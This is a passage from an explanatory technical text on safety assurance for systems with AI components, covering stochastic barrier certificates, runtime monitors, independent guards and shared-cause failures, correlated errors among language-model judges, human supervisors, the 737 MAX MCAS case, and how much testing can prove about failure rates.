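Some disturbances have no firm limit. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, a gust of any strength is possible, and a worst-case analysis can only conclude that the car might leave its lane. A barrier certificate gives a limit on the probability instead. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, describe a version for a fixed number of steps, based on work by the mathematician Harold Kushner. The certificate is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

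- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, B grows by at most *c* on average in one step.

The chance of reaching an unsafe state within *N* steps from a starting state *x*₀ is then at most

B(*x*₀) + *cN*

Suppose that B is 0.001 at the start, *c* is 0.000001 and the journey lasts 1,000 steps. Imagine a very large number of such journeys, each stopping as soon as it becomes unsafe. At the end, the average value of B is at most 0.001 + 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.002. B is at least 1 at the end of every unsafe journey, and it is never negative. If more than two journeys in 1,000 were unsafe, they alone would raise the average above 0.002, so the chance of an unsafe journey is at most 0.002. The analyst only has to check single steps rather than simulate whole journeys, an advantage that *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic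 Barrier Functions* (2022) emphasises.

The choice of B determines how tight the bound is. Suppose camera errors and wind together push the lane-keeping car by a random amount at each step, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The function B(*x*) = (*x*/0.9)² meets the conditions with *c* = 0.0123. Over 100 steps from the centre, this gives a bound of 1.23, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. With B(*x*) = (*x*/0.9)⁴, *c* falls to 0.00055 and the bound to 0.055, which is still far above the true probability of less than one in a trillion.

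Santoyo and colleagues find that polynomials of higher degree generally give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. They also give a formula that accounts for how strongly the system pulls B back down, which lowers the bound for the squared function from 1.23 to 0.71. An exact calculation would work backwards through every state and step, which soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves that a certificate of this kind gives an upper limit on the exact probability at every stage of that calculation.

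The bound also has to apply to a limited period. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, note that a system with normally distributed disturbances and a bounded safe region will almost surely leave that region eventually. No certificate can therefore give a useful bound for such a system over unlimited time.

### When the certificate is learned

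For complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to serve as B. They usually train it on sample states, have a separate program search for states that break the conditions, and retrain until the program finds none. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into training, so that a training loss of zero proves the certificate valid. Either way, the proof requires a model of how the system moves. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) learns certificates from sampled runs without such a model. The resulting bounds hold only with a stated confidence, and only if runs in real use resemble the sampled ones.

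A valid certificate can also stop holding when the machine or its surroundings change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test for this while the system is running. They use certificates with *c* = 0, so B should not rise on average. Their monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that B will rise. The size of the bet, λ, is set before the step, and the stake is then multiplied by 1 + λ × (change in B). The monitor raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the certificate holds, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 and causes a false alarm is at most one in 20.

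In the simplest way of betting, the stake equals the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.001, the alarm comes when B reaches 0.02. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm comes only when B reaches 2, when the system may already be unsafe. Cao and colleagues therefore bet more after B has risen steadily and nothing while its recent trend is downward.

With a valid certificate, the adjusted monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9 per cent of runs from any starting state. Further tests used either an invalid certificate or a valid one that became invalid when a disturbance was added partway through the run. The adjusted monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent for about 80 per cent of the starting states, compared with about 20 per cent for the simple version.

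They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced unsafe runs from 46 to 11 per cent. They lowered the alarm threshold early in the run here, which raised the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate from 10 to about 27 per cent, although no fault-free run triggered an alarm. In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm.

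The monitor detects that B is rising when it should not, but an alarm does not mean that an accident will follow. In the simulation with the added disturbance, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm, yet none became unsafe. The absence of an alarm also does not prove the certificate valid, especially in states the system has not visited.

### Bounds compared with estimated error rates

These methods differ from the confusion-matrix models used for TaxiNet in what they require and how cautious their results are:

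| Method | What it needs | How loose the result is | Size of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion-matrix model | Representative images; errors independent given the state | An estimate, which may be too high or too low | 15 states for TaxiNet; any size of network |
| Reachable sets | A firm limit on errors; a model of the motion | Assumes the worst errors at every step | Two or three variables in the vision examples |
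| Perception contract | A limit for each state; a conformance test | As for reachable sets, but adapts to the state | Six variables for the aircraft, 12 for a drone |
| Barrier certificate | The average change in B from every safe state | Can be too high by many orders of magnitude | Usually few variables; thousands in special cases |

Approximations in the software can make a worst-case analysis even looser. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, the region that a popular verification tool marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs.

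In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), learned certificates gave hard guarantees for random dynamics, but only in systems with up to five variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, but it considered worst-case disturbances instead of random ones, and its method works only for monotone systems. In a monotone system, raising any variable now never lowers any variable later, as when extra cars on one road never reduce traffic elsewhere. The method can therefore check the boundary of a region instead of every point inside it. Steering is not monotone, because a car further to the right may steer further to the left.

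An analyst can also combine a worst-case limit with an error rate. Suppose one estimate in 100,000 from the lane-keeping camera is wrong by more than 0.7 metres. Over 1,000 estimates, the chance of at least one such error is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent. If the wind stays within its limit, the car can leave its lane only after such an error, so the chance that it does is also at most 1 per cent. This bound is cautious, because one error of a metre moves a centred car only half a metre.

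Worst-case limits on perception error make sense only if errors have a size and engineers can model their effects. A position estimate can be wrong by 0.7 metres, for example, and equations of motion can predict the effect of that error. When a language-model agent deletes the wrong file, there is no comparable measure of the error or model of how it affects the people who needed the file.

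## Independent guards, and the failures they share with the AI

A guard is a separate and usually simpler mechanism that can block or override the AI component's output. For example, designers can prevent a language-model agent from deleting anything outside a scratch folder, even though nobody can measure the size of the error when it deletes the wrong file. Such a guard limits the harm even if nobody knows how often the AI errs, but only if the guard works when the AI fails.

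### Limits, fallbacks and stops

The simplest guard is an output limit. Suppose the delivery vehicle from the fault tree has a limiter that holds it to 10 metres a second, whatever speed the AI requests. Its stop guard, which has its own distance sensor, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the vehicle travels 3 metres in that time. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 10 metres. If the guard brakes for anything within 15 metres, the vehicle stops in time no matter what the detector reports. This calculation covers every error the AI could make, including those nobody has thought of. It depends on the limiter, the distance sensor and the brakes all working, and on no obstacle first appearing less than 13 metres away.

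An aircraft can't simply stop, so its guard needs something to hand control to. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller, which can be a neural network, normally runs the machine. At every step, a switch checks whether the simple controller could still recover from anywhere the complex one might take the machine before the next check. If not, the simple controller takes over at once. The states from which the simple controller can recover form an invariant set, like the strip of road in the lane-keeping example. The safety proof therefore has to cover the simple controller, the switch and the physics, but not the neural network. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) describes such a fallback as less efficient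 but trustworthy, and stresses that the warning has to come early enough for the recovery to work.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), engineers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety if the guard is sufficiently independent of it and they develop the guard to the integrity level that the component would otherwise have needed. This would be a poor choice for the delivery vehicle, because its guard alone would allow about one collision a year.

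Safety engineers use a hierarchy of controls that ranks removing the hazard first, engineered safeguards second, and measures that rely on people (warnings, procedures and training) last. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York apply this hierarchy to AI and contrast a drone with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A drone's guard can measure the danger independently of the AI. A rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest wall whatever route the AI has planned, and a simple rule can stop the drone when it gets too close.

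In sepsis treatment, a simple device cannot tell a harmful recommendation from a helpful one, because no instrument measures the right dose for a patient and even doctors are still unsure which treatment is best. A guard can cap the dose, or the change from one dose to the next, but a dose below the cap may still be wrong for the patient. Safety therefore has to depend more on how engineers design and train the model, and on the clinician who reads its advice.

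### Multiplying failure probabilities

In the vehicle's fault tree, a detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a guard that fails one time in 100 together let through one obstacle in 100,000, provided the guard is no worse on the obstacles the detector misses than on others. Suppose both are weaker at dusk, when a tenth of the obstacles appear. The detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles at dusk and 0.01 per cent in daylight, while the guard fails on 9 per cent at dusk and 0.1 per cent in daylight. Their overall failure rates are still about one in 1,000 and one in 100. But even if they fail independently within each kind of light, they fail together on about nine obstacles in 100,000, more than eight times the product of their overall rates. This is because an obstacle the detector misses is likely to have appeared at dusk, when the guard is also weak.

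Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two safeguards, or "channels", A and B, either of which can make the system safe:

P(both fail) = *p*(A fails) × *p*(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ is a channel's chance of failing on a particular kind of demand. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other. Engineers can measure each channel's failure rate separately without learning anything about the covariance.

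Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, note that developing the channels by deliberately different methods might even make the covariance negative, though nobody could be certain of this for a particular pair. They therefore ask an assessor how confident they are that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 per cent confident. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the worst possibility is that the channels always fail together. The bound is then

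0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴

This is a hundred times the one-in-a-million figure that multiplication gives, and almost all of it comes from the assessor's doubt.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two shutdown systems. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might have been able to argue that it contained no design faults.

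Let A be the complex channel, with a probability *p*_A of failing on a random demand. Let B be the simple guard, and let *p*_B be the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, which is impossible if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Therefore

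P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B

The last step is valid because whether the guard is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. A demand at dusk may be harder for both channels, but it cannot make a perfect guard imperfect. So once we know *p*_A and *p*_B, learning that A has failed does not change the probability that B is imperfect.

With *p*_A at one in 1,000 and *p*_B at one in 100, the bound is 10⁻⁵. The delivery vehicle's fault tree multiplied the same two numbers, but there one in 100 was a failure rate. Here it means a 99 per cent chance that the guard never fails and a 1 per cent chance that the system fails as often as one demand in 1,000. If every vehicle in a fleet has the same guard, these chances apply to the whole fleet at once, so a flaw in the guard could leave every vehicle unprotected.

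The delivery vehicle's own guard does not qualify because we know that it fails, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound is the detector's miss rate. Littlewood and Rushby also warn that perfection is the wrong notion for the link between a sensor reading and the event it should indicate, since a reading can be a better guide on some occasions than on others. For example, a proof that the guard brakes whenever its sensor reads less than 15 metres does not cover wrong readings caused by rain on the sensor.

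Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement. They call a guard quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some very small figure ε, and redefine *p*_B as the probability that it is not quasi-perfect. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

If ε is one in a million and the other figures are unchanged, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so giving up strict perfection changes the result only slightly.

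In practice nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less. Suppose the assessor considers two cases equally likely. If the developers understood the requirements, *p*_A is 0.0002 and *p*_B is 0.002. If they did not, *p*_A is 0.0018 and *p*_B is 0.018. The average *p*_A is 0.001 and the average *p*_B is 0.01. Multiplying these averages gives 10⁻⁵, but multiplying *p*_A by *p*_B in each case and then averaging gives 1.64 × 10⁻⁵.

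Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* for faults common to both channels, such as a mistaken requirement, and assuming that any such fault always makes the system fail. The bound is then approximately *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced both *p*_A and *p*_B to one in 10,000, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would fall only to about 10⁻⁵.

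A related method drops the assumption about the assessor's beliefs and instead tells the assessor to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that *p*_B is too can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But the rule doesn't limit how high that probability could be if the claim is wrong, so it cannot supply the average failure probability that a fault tree needs.

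### Shared causes in the delivery vehicle

For ordinary guards, engineers often use the beta factor, the fraction β of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its backup. Suppose that 5 per cent of the detector's misses happen in conditions that also blind the guard, such as thick spray from a lorry. In the other 95 per cent, the guard fails one time in 100 as before. The guard then fails in

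0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or 5.95 per cent of the detector's misses. Multiplying by the miss rate and adding brake failures gives about 6.05 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per obstacle, up from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

| Misses that also blind the guard | Collisions per obstacle | One collision in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 900 years |
| 1% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 480 years |
| 5% | 6.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 165 years |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 years |
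| All | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 10 years |

Improving the guard does little to reduce risk when a shared cause can make both the guard and the AI fail. With β at 5 per cent, cutting the guard's other failures from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the collision rate by only 14 per cent. Without the shared cause, the same improvement would reduce it by more than 80 per cent.

Tests of the guard alone would not reveal the problem either. The blinding conditions occur at only one obstacle in 20,000, so they raise the guard's overall failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.005 per cent. Engineers have to test the detector and the guard together, or look for the shared conditions directly.

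The shared cause can also reverse the comparison between the AI and the human driver it replaced. With the same guard and brakes, the driver's figure was 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the AI's without the shared cause. If spray blinds the detector and the guard together, but the driver's misses are independent of the guard's, the vehicle is almost three times as dangerous with the AI as it was with the driver. If 5 per cent of the driver's misses also coincide with a blinded guard, the AI is again about twice as safe as the driver.

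Designers try to keep β low by giving the guard a different kind of sensor from the AI's. For instance, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests comparing distances from a laser scanner with those from a stereo camera. The guard also needs protection from the AI, because a guard that the AI can disable, rewrite or persuade is not independent of it.

### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

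Different designs can share failures even without a common sensor or power supply. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

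The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding of geometry. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of those angles.

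The published counts also show that a second program would have helped. An average program failed on 702 tests in a million. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13, which is some 36 times as many as independence would predict but still only 1/54 as many as one program alone. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single small application and did not mean that multiple versions were useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require.

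The question has returned because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, and because developers use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

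Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.39, and a standard formula for *k* voters turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, because an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. How often models fail together also depends on the subject. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 17 models all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, but the models in a larger group never all failed on the same question in a set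 of 130 graduate-level science questions.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with correlation ρ, the probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Under one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Under another method, that share rose slightly. Selecting for diversity more directly may work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models by how differently they construct their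 answers. By majority vote, these groups gave about 10 per cent fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

Correlation matters far more when failures are rare. In the delivery vehicle, 5 per cent of the detector's misses also blind the guard. That corresponds to a ρ of only 0.016, yet it multiplies the risk of a collision by more than five. If the detector and the guard were as strongly correlated as language models from different families, with a ρ of 0.26, the guard would fail in 83 per cent of the detector's misses. The comparison is only illustrative, because a distance sensor and a camera network have much less in common than two language models do. Still, it suggests that a second model trained on similar data makes a poor guard for a system that has to be very safe.

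### Needless stops

A guard can also act when it should not. If the delivery vehicle's guard checks its sensor ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, it stops the vehicle needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving, but it prevents a collision only about once in ten years. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a second term to the risk, the rate of false alarms multiplied by the loss each one causes.

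The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor falsely signaled that a data connection had failed. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays.

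Suppressing false alarms can also block a guard's correct warnings. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system discarded that device's signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which could have given a much earlier warning.

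Engineers often pair learned perception with a guard that checks for unfamiliar inputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that the perception network's own confidence score is no substitute. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) tested such a guard on simulated city streets with artificial rain. An object detector looked for cars and pedestrians, and a second network checked for images unlike those in its training data, which contained little or no rain. The car braked if either network raised an alarm.

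They used a fault tree for each kind of failure, and gave a missed obstacle a severity of 3 and a needless stop a severity of 1:

risk = 3 × P(missed obstacle) + 1 × P(needless stop)

The risk score fell by two thirds, from 0.6337 for the best system without the guard to 0.2104 for the best system with it. Yuhas and Easwaran call this a 42.3 per cent reduction, which is the absolute difference between the two scores.

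Most of the remaining risk came from needless stops, which means more than one picture in ten made the car brake unnecessarily. At four pictures a second, such a car would hardly be usable. The benefit also depends on the weather, and eight of the ten rain levels in the data counted as unfamiliar. A car that mostly drives in dry weather would gain less.

The two networks also shared a small graphics processor, which could run only one at a time. If the guard took too long, the object detector missed its deadline and the car did nothing. This is a cascading failure, in which one part causes another to fail. The chosen design avoided this failure by giving the object detector smaller images. The fault trees included these missed deadlines but assumed that the two networks' errors were otherwise independent.

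Other studies measure the same trade-off with three scores defined in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022): the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost when the guard rejects good outputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a combination of guards for an aircraft's landing camera reduced the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability loss of 0.275.

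Guards that learn to recognise failing behaviour are weaker still on real robots. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested three such guards on robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Given one failed run and one successful run, the guards rated the failed run as riskier 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

### People as guards

Many designs rely on a person to catch the AI's errors. Before the Tempe crash, the safety driver looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If emergencies arrive at random and a driver who is looking down never reacts in time, the driver misses at least one emergency in three. That failure rate is too high for even the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Two people who each looked away 34 per cent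 of the time, independently of each other, would both be looking away only 12 per cent of the time.

Better training may not solve this, because people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. A more reliable AI makes this problem worse, since its supervisor has fewer errors to catch. A short test with many errors will therefore probably overestimate how well people catch them on a long shift with hardly any.

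An attentive person also needs enough time to act. At the Tempe car's speed, a car braking hard takes about 28 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would therefore need a warning about three seconds before impact to stop in time. The car's software sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to stop the car.

### When a component outgrows its guard

A bound also no longer holds if somebody gives the component more authority than the bound assumed. This happened with MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that had no learned parts. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it acted only if the wing met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was under unusually high acceleration, so one faulty sensor could not trigger it. It could move the stabiliser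 by no more than 0.6 degrees, which kept the effect of any error small.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger it. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so the limit applied to each activation, not the total. Two activations without a correction would move the stabiliser about 5 degrees, roughly as far as it could go. The safety assessment that engineers at the US aviation regulator had seen still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees.

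The pilots were the remaining guard. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, but in a 2012 Boeing simulator session, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one angle sensor on each aircraft repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

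The delivery vehicle could lose its bound in the same way. Suppose the company raises the speed limiter from 10 to 15 metres a second and changes nothing else. The vehicle now travels 4.5 metres before the guard reacts and another 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 27 metres to stop, but the guard still acts when an obstacle is 15 metres away. At full speed, whenever the detector misses a stationary obstacle, the vehicle hits it at about 11 metres a second, even if the guard works as designed.

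## What a test record can prove about a failure rate

The delivery vehicle's fault tree assumes that the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and that the guard fails one time in 100. In a real project, engineers would need evidence for these figures, and the most direct evidence is a count of failures in tests or in use. If a learned detector has a failure probability at all, as the fault tree also assumes, the number of tests limits how low a probability the count can demonstrate.

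### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Turned round, *n* tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure probability, with 95 per cent confidence. This is the rule of three. To show that its detector misses no more than one obstacle in 1,000, the delivery company needs 3,000 obstacles without a miss. One vehicle would take 30 years to meet that many, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 11 days.

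A detector that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. If it misses exactly one obstacle in 1,000, it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without a miss, whereas a detector ten times better has a 74 per cent chance. The company can instead run a longer test that allows some misses:

| Failures seen | 95 per cent upper bound | Tests needed to show one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
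| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

It has to choose a row before it starts. If it moves down a row each time the detector misses, a poor detector gets several chances to pass.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a test. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could show that it matched human drivers on injuries by driving fewer than four million miles without one.

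A record with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would require a fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles and cause about 96 deaths. This would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release.

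### Rates beyond the reach of testing

Civil aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour is even harder to demonstrate by testing. By the rule of three, it requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Even 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century, and any change to the system in that time would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still applied.

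In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that no available method could demonstrate such a rate for complex software before it entered service. They examined tests, extrapolation from a falling failure rate, redundancy and good development practice. Each could support a limited claim, and combining them supported a stronger one, but the result often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. They concluded that society had to accept such systems with limited confidence, set less demanding targets, or do without them.

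*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returned to the subject and found the basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but after a billion simulated demands, the weakest part of the argument may be the simulator or the program that decides whether each response was correct.

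Littlewood and Strigini also rejected two common readings of their work. They had set no universal limit on the failure probability that testing can support, because that depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. Some people nevertheless cited the work as proof that nobody could claim a probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Others used it to defend certifying aircraft software without any failure figure. Littlewood and Strigini held that a calculation is useful even when it leaves an assessor with little confidence in a system, because it shows how far the evidence falls short.

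### Adding what the assessor already believes

Under the rule of three, a fleet with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. This does not mean that a fleet with a clean record has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. To calculate the probability that the fleet is safe, an assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that describes what they believed before the test. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the record.

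When failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the result, and few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the prior consistent with that belief that is least favourable to the system.

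Their assessor makes two statements about a car's unknown rate of fatal accidents per mile, *X*. With probability θ, the rate is no higher than ε, the goal that the engineers were aiming for. And it is certainly no lower than *p*_l, because a tyre can burst however good the software is. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that *X* is no higher than some required bound *p*, which is less strict than ε. The theorem states that the least favourable prior has only two possible values, *x*₁ at or below ε with probability θ, and *x*₃ above ε with probability 1 − θ. After *k* fatal accidents in *n* miles, the confidence that *X* ≤ *p* is at least

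θ*L*(*x*₁) / [θ*L*(*x*₁) + (1 − θ)*L*(*x*₃)], where *L*(*x*) = *x*^*k* (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *k*)

*L*(*x*) is the chance of the observed record if the true rate is *x*.

When there have been no deaths, *x*₁ equals ε and *x*₃ lies just above *p*. A car much worse than *p* would soon kill someone, so the bad car that is hardest to detect is one that barely misses the requirement. Among good cars, a clean record gives the least support to one that only just meets the engineers' goal.

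Zhao and colleagues use the human death rate as the requirement, and they set the goal at a hundredth of that rate and *p*_l at one in 10¹⁵. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car meets the goal, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death to give 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The RAND calculation required 275 million miles. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure beforehand, the car needs 476 million.

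The saving comes entirely from the prior. For a clean record, the formula reduces to

*n* ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

At a θ of 50 per cent, this gives 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure. At 90 per cent, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. This is a weak test, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. Similarly, if the delivery company were 90 per cent sure that its detector missed no more than one obstacle in 10,000, it could show that the miss rate was no more than one in 1,000 with about 830 obstacles instead of 3,000.

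Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem could justify 90 per cent confidence, before a car has driven on public roads, that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The subsystem would contain no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional means. This argument would be persuasive for a subsystem that stops a slow vehicle in front of obstacles, but much less so for one that has to prevent every kind of fatal crash in city traffic.

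If the record includes one death, the formula with the same 90 per cent prior requires about 1.6 billion miles to show that the car is as safe as a human driver, 22 times as many as with no deaths. By comparison, the requirement rises only from 275 million miles under the rule of three to 435 million under its equivalent for one failure. The formula's requirement rises so much because the least favourable prior now puts its 90 per cent on a car that kills someone once in 10¹⁵ miles, and one death almost rules out such a car. The assumed *p*_l therefore has a large effect on the result, although it had none when there were no deaths.

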